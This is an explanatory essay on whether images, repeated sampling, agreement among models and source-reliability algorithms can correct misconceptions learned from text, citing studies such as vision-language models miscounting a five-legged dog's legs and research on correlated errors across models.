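Cameras and other sensors can supply observations that calculation can't, and their errors should be mostly unrelated to the mistakes of the people who wrote the training text. But a model that receives an image may still give the answer it learned to expect instead of what the image shows. In tests designed to provoke this mistake, recent models make it on about a quarter to a half of the questions.

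### Can text alone describe the world?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't help an islander who is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

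Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are useful but don't understand the physical world, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In *AI for the Real World*, he estimated what they miss for Gamble, whose firm has invested in his company. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. The total alone is weak evidence that vision provides more information than text, since 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each would be about as large, and much of what an eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier.

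The usual reply is that writers live in the world, so their text reflects much of its structure. A model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the US flag has 50 stars, just as a person blind from birth can learn that bananas are yellow.

Both sides could be partly right, but neither argument establishes whether an image will correct a belief learned from text. Researchers can test this by showing a model a picture that contradicts such a belief.

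### What people leave out of text

Text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because people mention the unusual more often than the obvious, a tendency called *reporting bias*. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books.

Researchers asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the answers with book text and with the predictions of language models. In the books, the names of objects that come in any colour followed a colour word 20.3% of the time, compared with 5.6% for objects with one typical colour. The models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the colour counts in the books but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings, so the models had learned how people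 write about colour better than they had learned the objects' actual colours.

Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each model, they trained a small classifier on up to 311 objects to predict an object's colours from the model's internal representation of its name, then tested the classifier on other objects. The correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, compared with 0.54 and 0.55 for the best versions of the text-only models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Training on images seems to have helped, although CLIP also differed from the other models in its training text and method.

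These results are now mostly of historical interest. Later models have learned well what familiar things look like, and they have almost the opposite problem. They describe a thing's usual appearance when the picture shows something else.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five models that accept both images and text: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also changed flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and reviewed the images by hand. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

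All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05%. This average overstates their performance because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy and half of the images were unaltered. Without the illusions, the average was 11.4%, and for animals it was 2.1%.

About 76% of all answers matched the one Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. On animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. If the models had only failed to see the images clearly, their miscounts would have varied more. The errors were also stable, as one would expect if the models had learned these answers. When the researchers ran the test five times on two of the models, the most common answer to a question came up 93% of the time on average.

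Not all of these errors come from text. One part of the test used grids that the researchers invented, in which a single cell broke the pattern. The models could not have read about these grids, yet 56% of their wrong answers matched the surrounding cells, apparently because the models formed an expectation from the picture itself.

To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Using the output of the model's image-processing component, the classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. So the image component's output contained information about the extra leg, but the model's answers didn't reflect it. Weak counting explains part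 of the failure, since the complete model also told four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time.

The table shows how hints, tools and changes to the images affected accuracy. The first four rows are averages over the five models, and the last row covers only the largest images.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image | 17.1% | 18.9% |
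| Asked to double-check the answer | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Subject's name written on the image | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| Background removed | 17.1% | 38.1% |
| o4-mini given tools to zoom and crop | 23.2% | 25.1% |

General hints barely helped. A much stronger hint raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals from 10% to 61%. The hint included one normal and one five-legged example, both labelled as verified, and a statement that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the normal number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but it still usually miscounted the legs, and its accuracy rose only to 8%. A user would have to know most of the answer already to give such a hint.

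The zoom and crop tools helped little because o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. When it did use them, it was right 52% of the time, though it may have chosen questions where the tools were more useful. On questions about animals, it was right only 8% of the time even with the tools.

### Results for newer models

Newer models do better on this test, but it is unclear by how much. Vo and colleagues measured 31% for GPT-5. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 36% on the altered game boards and 33% on the logos, compared with 0% and 12% for GPT-4.1. The *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard* (2026) on the comparison site AnotherWrapper lists 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro. That listing is weak evidence on its own, but it is a reason not to assume that every new model fails.

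Three papers tested this more broadly. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of normal and altered images with mostly small counts, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, used altered objects, logos and brain scans, and reminded the models of what was usual. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, collected 4,500 images of scenes that are rare but possible. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most leading models said 114, the correct answer.

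| Test and model | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on conflicting images | Gave the expected answer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues, average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | not tested | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 65.9% | 30.4% |
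| Ma and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 68.0% | 28.6% |

In CounterCount, the majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered images, although people saw each image for only a few seconds. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the normal images and 47.5% on the altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off its reasoning, so this may not be its best performance.

The models were much worse at noticing a missing part than an added one. They gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when a part was removed, compared with 22% to 36% when one was added. That would be a serious weakness in a system that inspects machines for missing bolts.

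The figures from Ma and colleagues come closest to a correction rate. They first asked each model the questions without the images and kept only the ones it got wrong. Adding the image then corrected 66% to 70% of those answers for the three commercial models. The test can't give an overturn rate, because every image contradicted the usual expectation. Most of these expectations were true in general, such as that dogs have four legs or that the sum comes to 114. The test therefore measures whether a model accepts an exception, which may be easier or harder than giving up a false general belief.

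The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the 7-billion version. Ma and colleagues found the opposite for the same two models, with 37% for the larger and 55% for the smaller. They conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem, and the large models' error rates support that. In their overall results, though, larger models nearly always did better than smaller ones in the same family.

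Reasoning also has an inconsistent effect. It raised accuracy on altered images by an average of 3.8 points in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested this way. But when Ma and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step, its accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Sun and colleagues found that showing a close-up of the altered part raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For the six open models, the most helpful close-up changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. The researchers centred the close-ups on the altered part, which a system working alone would have to find.

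### Why the expectation often wins

One explanation, from *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), is that the language component of these systems trains on far more text than the combined system sees in paired images and text. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that training rewards a right answer whether or not the model used the image. If most dogs in the training images have four legs, a model can answer "four" every time and rarely be wrong.

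Models can also favor text over sound. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which the words of a recording contradicted the speaker's tone of voice. Twelve models scored between 6% and 31% on questions about the voice, and followed the words 64% of the time. But the review also found the reverse in models that control robots, which tend to follow what they see and ignore the instruction. In one case, removing the instruction made little difference to success on a set of tasks. Which input a model neglects may depend on which one it could ignore in training and still perform well.

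A model should sometimes rely on what it expects rather than on what an image shows. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with a question about either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour. A single odd picture should change only the answer about the colour in the picture.

It can be reasonable to doubt what an image appears to show, even when the question is about the image itself. Suppose one dog photo in 100,000 shows five legs, and a model misreads one ordinary dog in 1,000 as having five. If it always recognises a real fifth leg, only about 1% of the dogs that appear to have five legs really do. A second photo of the same dog from another angle, with independent errors, would raise the probability to about 91% if it also appeared to show five legs. This reason for doubt is weaker in these experiments,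 since the altered parts were clear enough for people to count.

### How robots combine sensors

Robots face a simpler version of this problem when two sensors measure the same quantity and disagree. If each sensor is right on average and their errors are independent, the standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation. For readings x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the combined estimate is

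(x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to a wall, with standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm. Their variances are 1 and 4, so weighting by inverse variance gives the first sensor 80% of the weight and the second 20%. If the first reads 100 cm and the second 105 cm, the estimate is 101 cm. Its variance is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89 cm, slightly more precise than the first sensor alone. An equal average would have a standard deviation of 1.12 cm, which is worse than ignoring the second sensor.

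Now suppose both sensors read 3 cm too far, perhaps because someone calibrated them against the same faulty ruler. The weights add to 100%, so the combined estimate is also 3 cm too far. Its typical error, including both bias and random error, is √(9 + 0.8), or 3.13 cm, compared with 3.16 cm for the better sensor alone. Adding a thousand more sensors calibrated with that ruler wouldn't reduce the 3 cm bias. Comparing the readings wouldn't reveal it either, because the bias cancels when you subtract one reading from another.

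Engineers call a failure of several parts for one reason a *common-cause failure*. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, documented one on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 that left Bilbao in November 2014. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle at which its wings met the air, and two of them froze in position during the climb. The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected any that disagreed with the other two, which protects against one bad reading. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. They wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed its nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

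### Training on images, looking and measuring again

A system can use images in training, look at one while answering, or act to obtain a new measurement. The evidence differs for each.

The gain in CLIP's knowledge of colour is evidence that training on images can supply information that text leaves out. But training images usually come with captions or labels written by people. Paik and colleagues note that the text in many image datasets is even more prone to reporting bias than ordinary text, presumably because viewers can already see that a banana is yellow. A caption can also repeat a falsehood that the image can't contradict. For example, a caption might claim that Edison invented the early lamp in a photograph, but the photograph shows only the lamp's shape.

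AI-generated images can reproduce the biases of the model that made them. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Training a model on such images would give it apparent visual evidence for the expected answer.

More training on text can also correct some of these errors. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of rare but real situations, chosen to contradict its strongest expectations. Its accuracy on their images that conflict with such expectations rose from 51% to 59%. This suggests that the errors arose partly because the original training text rarely mentioned exceptions. People do like to write about unusual things, but perhaps books mention some exceptions, such as green bananas, more often than others, such as five-legged dogs.

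The most evidence supports looking at an image while answering, and the correction rates of 66% to 70% are the best direct measurements. These rates apply only to questions an image can settle, such as how many legs an animal has or whether a bolt is missing, and not to questions such as who invented something or whether a drug works.

An AI system that can take new measurements could correct more errors than one limited to existing data. For example, many people believe that a heavy ball always falls much faster than a light one of the same size. A robot could drop an iron ball and a wooden one from head height and film them landing at almost the same time. This result would not depend on what people have written. LeCun's company is building systems meant to predict the consequences of actions, which would help in choosing such experiments, but its plans are not evidence that the systems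 work.

There is very little evidence on whether current models would correct a misconception this way. o4-mini only zoomed in on an existing image, which adds no new measurement. Sun and colleagues prepared their close-ups in advance, so they didn't test whether a model could decide what to inspect. A model that is confident in a falsehood may not run the experiment, for the same reason it may not search the web.

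The model would also have to read the result correctly. A model reading a dial through a camera could report the number it expected instead of the one shown, as the models did with the boy's sum. Sending the reading as digits would avoid that mistake, but models sometimes ignore correct numbers even from a calculator.

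## Does agreement among several models show that an answer is true?

When a claim can't be checked by calculation or with a camera, an easy alternative is to ask a model several times, or ask several models, and use the most common answer. This removes some of the mistakes that a model makes on one attempt but not on the next. It is much less effective against mistakes that models share, so agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true, although disagreement is a useful warning that it may be wrong.

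### Voting, cross-examination and debate

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Self-consistency* is the method of asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Other systems poll several models and count their answers as votes.

Cohen and colleagues proposed *cross-examination* in 2023. One model asks another follow-up questions about a claim and looks for contradictions in the replies. This could expose an invented birthday, but it is less likely to expose a popular legend, because the training text contains consistent details about the legend.

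In a *debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and arguments, and then revise their own. This can expose mistakes, but the models don't always settle on the right answer. In the debates that Slocum and colleagues ran, for example, models mostly kept the falsehoods they had learned. If all the models have learned the same misconception, they may not disagree in the first place.

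Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes an upper limit on the accuracy of these methods. A system that has to choose among its models' answers will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong. A debate can exceed this limit only by producing an answer that no model gave at the start.

### When the right answer wins the vote

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p, and its most common wrong answer makes up a share w of all its wrong answers. With enough samples, the right answer wins the vote if p > w(1 − p), which is the same as

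p > w / (1 + w)

If the most common wrong answer gets 20% of the wrong votes, the right answer can win with 17% of all votes. If it gets 87% of the wrong votes, the right answer needs about 47% of all votes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong answers to mathematics problems match. They sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from each of two sets, and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On AIME, a competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of all wrong answers. On the generally easier MATH set, it made up 65% to 87%.

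Voting can help a lot in some kinds of mathematics, because a model that makes a slip will often make a different one next time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to verifiers, which can pick out a right answer even if it is rare. But majority voting uses no verifier, and Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes its benefit to accuracy as well established.

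When a model repeats a misconception on most attempts, voting makes the final answer more likely to be wrong, as in Condorcet's theorem when voters are usually wrong.

### A test of five voting rules

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether voting makes models more truthful on questions with no convenient way to check the answers. They used five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered 335 yes-or-no or true-or-false questions: 100 factual questions from the BoolQ dataset, 100 about common sense from Com2Sense, 100 about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question.

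The researchers compared a simple majority with four other rules. One took the most confident answer, one weighted votes by the model's stated confidence, and one weighted them by each answer's predicted popularity. The fourth, called *Surprisingly Popular*, picked the answer that got more votes than predicted.

Suppose 80% of a group wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and predict that 95% will agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg, but predict that 80% will say Philadelphia. The average prediction is 92%, so Philadelphia gets fewer votes than predicted and the rule rejects it. The rule works only if some voters know the truth and also expect the others to get it wrong.

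None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer, whether the votes came from one model or all five models. The table shows how a simple majority vote within each model performed on two of the tests.

| Model | BoolQ, one answer | BoolQ, majority of 25 | Humanity's Last Exam, one answer | Humanity's Last Exam, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
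| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

Weighting votes by confidence raised GPT-OSS-120B's BoolQ score to 84.0% but lowered its score on Humanity's Last Exam to 8.4%. Every method did about as well as guessing on the questions about later events, which isn't surprising if none of the models had much relevant information.

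Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are far below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because its compilers rejected questions that leading models could answer. On these questions, the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time. The paper is inconsistent here, because its appendix reports large gains from the rule on the same test.

The Com2Sense results are also puzzling. Voting appeared to cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 65% to 41%. For that to happen, at least 40% of its answers to the questions that the vote got wrong must have been right. Votes that close should often change from one round of sampling to the next, but adjusting the temperature changed the majority answer in only 1.5% of cases on this test. The paper doesn't explain the drop, which may come from a scoring problem.

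The experiment is good evidence that voting doesn't reliably correct wrong answers, but weaker evidence that it doesn't help at all. With 100 questions or fewer per test, it could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and it included no commercial models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting, but the formula above suggests otherwise, because every wrong vote on such a question goes to the same answer.

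### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer to these questions 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

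More accurate models were more likely to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from the same company also shared more mistakes, but on Helm the increase was only about 2 percentage points.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a faulty answer key would make all well-informed models appear to share a mistake. Accurate models would look especially alike, because faulty keys would account for a larger share of their few apparent errors.

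Shared mistakes also distort results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a specialist field. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

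Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, as well as their average of 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on what it is compared with, and a user without an answer key may not know which model is best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore very weak evidence that the models have knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

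Chen's results show that multiple-choice tests can hide errors that all the tested models share. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with the options shown, at least one model got each question right. Chen then asked 79 questions from the same set without the options, and a panel of five model judges found that every model tested got the same 10 questions (12.7%) wrong.

### What an extra vote adds

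Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models approved or rejected worked mathematics solutions, computer programs, answers to TruthfulQA questions, and claims paired with evidence. Li and Hai then scored groups of votes with a loss that counts both rejected good items and accepted bad ones.

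Sampling one model three times and taking the majority reduced this loss by only 0.001 on average, because the model nearly always repeated its verdict. The models probably repeated their verdicts partly because they had to answer in one word. When five of them could reason first, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts on false claims fell from about 1.00 to 0.80.

Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. This figure describes an underlying score, which Li and Hai use to model each verdict. A model approves an item if its score falls on one side of a threshold, and part of the score is common to all the models. If each model is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and the scores have correlation ρ, the majority vote of an unlimited number of models is still wrong with probability

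Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, this comes to about 14%. Adding models can therefore cut the error rate from 20% to 14%, but no further.

The TruthfulQA items come closest to testing inherited errors, because each false answer was a plausible misconception. Among the eight leading models that Li and Hai accessed through an API, the correlation on these false answers averaged 0.78. It was still 0.76 when the models could reason first, although the margin of error was wide. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ = 0.78, the formula gives an error rate of 17% even with an unlimited number of models.

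Increasing the group from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss by 21% on claims paired with evidence and by 11% on TruthfulQA items. It raised the loss by 3% on mathematics, where many of the small models scored close to chance.

### Diverse panels and trained combinations

Some ways of combining models do better than a plain majority vote, but they tend to rely on labelled answers. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose how many approvals a group of models should require, given how serious a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection. On the other half, this reduced the loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting, which ignores how serious each mistake is. About four fifths of the reduction came from taking seriousness into account, and the rest from modelling how the models' errors were related.

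Chen tested all 455 possible panels of three models from a pool of 15. On a harder set of questions, the majority vote scored 10 points lower on average than the panel's best member, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

Diverse panels did better when Chen limited them to models of similar accuracy. Three different models then beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. On a mathematics test the advantage was 2.0 points, too small to be statistically clear. Chen needed graded answers to find models of similar accuracy, so someone without an answer key couldn't build such a panel the same way.

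Chen also trained *routers*, programs that choose which model should answer each question. On one mix of tests, choosing a model that was right whenever there was one would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. The best router achieved about 9% of that gain, and the margin of error included zero. Two other routers did worse than always using the best model. The wording of a question seems to give little indication of which model will get it right.

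### Why models share mistakes

Models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages and books, so the same misconceptions appear in their training data. Their developers also train them in similar ways.

Developers also train new models on the output of older ones. Alpaca, the model that Joshi and colleagues trained on true answers, had learned to follow instructions by training on examples that an OpenAI model wrote. A new model can pick up an error this way even if its developers never trained it on the page where the error began.

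Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Separate training on similar text seems unlikely to produce such a close match, so the models may have a common origin, or the leaderboard's records may contain a mistake.

Models also agree for reasons other than shared facts and misconceptions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models tended to make the same choice. Their agreement reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both models in a pair chose the four letters equally often, they would make the same choice about 51% of the time at that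 level of agreement, compared with 25% by chance.

Kappa already corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so the models must have responded to the particular strings in similar ways. The researchers attribute this to similarities in how the models are built and learn. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause.

### How much agreement is worth

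Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table also includes a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, with 10 answers to each of 48 questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong, at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong, less agreement |
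|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 88% | 36% | 83% |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.2, while lower agreement divided them by about 1.7. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the factors were about 1.9 and 2.3. The 83% figure for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from only about six questions.

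Agreement was generally more informative on AIME, where its correlation with correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA, where it ranged from 0.20 to 0.38. Repeated mistakes probably lead to different numbers on AIME more often than they lead to different choices among GPQA's four options. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found a modestly higher index of agreement on GPQA than on AIME.

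Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of them. Shuffling is therefore a simple way to find answers that look more certain than they are.

Asking a second company's model doesn't eliminate shared errors. On the 14 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as chance would produce. These are small numbers from older models, and Ding notes that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

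Measuring disagreement can still show where more work is worthwhile. Ding calculated that a system could use 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors, if it stopped sampling once the answers agreed. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests that polling could help identify questions that need a search, a tool or a human opinion. This should work best for slips and fabrications, because models that share a misconception may not disagree.

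## How can a system assess sources that disagree?

When sources disagree, a system can do better than count how many support each answer if it knows how reliable each source is and where each one got its information. But reliability scores can favour a copied falsehood if the system doesn't recognise the copies. Current methods are also better at detecting a conflict than at finding the right answer.

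### How fact-checkers judge a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information on social and political issues. The historians and students often trusted features that anyone can fake, such as official-looking logos.

The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study it closely. The fact-checkers skimmed it, then opened other websites in new tabs to see what others said about it, a habit known as *lateral reading*. In one task, participants had to find out who had financed a California lawsuit, and the fact-checkers quickly found credible information, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*.

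Opening more tabs isn't enough by itself. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students also read laterally but searched poorly. They clicked on whatever ranked highest and didn't put quotation marks around exact phrases. An AI system that reads only the top few results has the same weakness. Searching for an exact phrase can be especially useful because it may lead to the page where a claim began and show that many later reports come from it.

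### Estimating trust from agreement

A *truth-discovery* algorithm estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. Yin, Han and Yu developed a well-known one, TruthFinder, in the late 2000s to deal with conflicting data on the web, as Raja (2026) recounts in *Grading the Narrators*. A simple version of the idea has four steps:

1. Give every source the same trust.
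2. Score each claim by adding up the trust of the sources that make it, then dividing by the total trust of all the sources that answered the question.
3. Set each source's trust to the average score of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

An algorithm can judge sources by how often they agree with others. This works well when sources make scattered mistakes, because their wrong answers rarely match. Suppose two websites disagree about a date. On 20 other questions, the first agreed with other sources 19 times and the second only 12. The first website is probably more accurate, so the algorithm will tend to prefer its date.

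Copying undermines this reasoning. Suppose five websites give the year a bridge opened. Two give the right year, 1932, which they got separately from the town's records. Another misprinted it as 1923, and two more copied the misprint, so a majority vote picks 1923.

The algorithm also picks 1923, the false year. That year scores 60% in the first round, so the algorithm assigns more trust to the three websites that give it than to the two that checked the records. The score then rises to 69% in the second round, 77% in the third and 98% in the tenth. The scores change less if the websites also answer other questions on which all five agree, but the copiers still end up with more trust.

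### Recognising copies

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines as false reports that spread this way.

In the same year, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, proposed a way to account for copying between sources. It relies on the fact that a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. In the earlier example, where sources were right 80% of the time and there were 100 possible wrong answers, a shared mistake multiplied the odds of copying by 500, while a shared right answer multiplied them by only 1.25.

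Suppose the odds that one website copied the other start at 1 to 1,000 for any two of the five websites. If two of the websites that give 1923 also share three unusual mistakes about other bridges, the odds rise to 125,000 to 1. If the two websites that checked the records share ten right answers, the odds rise only to about 1 to 107.

Treating the three copies as one source reverses the result. Under the same assumptions, a source gives the right year 80% of the time and any particular wrong year 0.2% of the time, so each independent source multiplies the odds of its year over the other by 400. If the two years start out equally likely, the odds are 400 to 1 for 1923 when all five websites are counted separately, but 400 to 1 for 1932 when the three copies are counted as one.

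The calculation depends on knowing which shared answers are mistakes. If a system started by assuming the majority was right, the two accurate websites would appear to share a mistake, and the system might discount them instead. It helps to have some questions whose answers are already settled, for example by a calculation or an original record.

Two authors who separately picked up a popular misconception may also look as if one copied the other. Discounting their agreement is usually still right, because it was weak evidence.

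Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied a similar idea in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, scoring the reliability of web pages by whether their facts were correct, not by how many other pages linked to them. They extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. A manual check of some of the results supported the scores. Their model is also designed to separate a page's own errors from errors in extraction. For example, if a page debunks the Edison legend but a program records it as repeating the legend, the page shouldn't lose trust.

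A score of this kind can only be as good as the system's judgement of which facts are correct. If the system counts a misconception as a fact, it raises the score of a page that repeats the misconception and lowers the score of a page that corrects it.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Modern systems can also check a written answer by splitting it into short claims, searching for evidence on each, judging whether the evidence supports it, and revising the answer. For example, the sentence "Edison, a native of Ohio, invented the light bulb in 1879" contains separate claims about where he came from, who invented the bulb and when. Splitting them lets the system keep the true claim about Ohio while correcting the one about the inventor.

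Each step can introduce an error. A system might change the claim that Edison made an early practical light bulb to say that he made the first one. It might then search for pages about Edison and find mostly the legend, misjudge a page that corrects it, or revise the answer without using the correction.

In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured several of these steps. They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to assess whether each retrieved document supports an answer. The model then labels the documents as a group as having no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, it either answers with citations or refuses because the evidence is insufficient. The 736 test questions came with their documents supplied, so the test didn't measure the search step.

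*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measured how faithfully an 8-billion-parameter model extracted claims from 100 passages. The table combines this result with Mishra and colleagues' results.

| Step | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a claim | Faithful to human annotations (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.4% |
| Judge a document | A panel of language models agrees with most human reviewers (Mishra and colleagues) | 92% |
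| Decide whether to answer | Trained models answer or refuse correctly (Mishra and colleagues) | 93% to 98% |
| Write the answer | Claims have both a supporting document and a citation (Mishra and colleagues) | 79% to 86% |
| Reach the right conclusion | Answer adopts the expected conclusion (Mishra and colleagues) | 63% to 75% |
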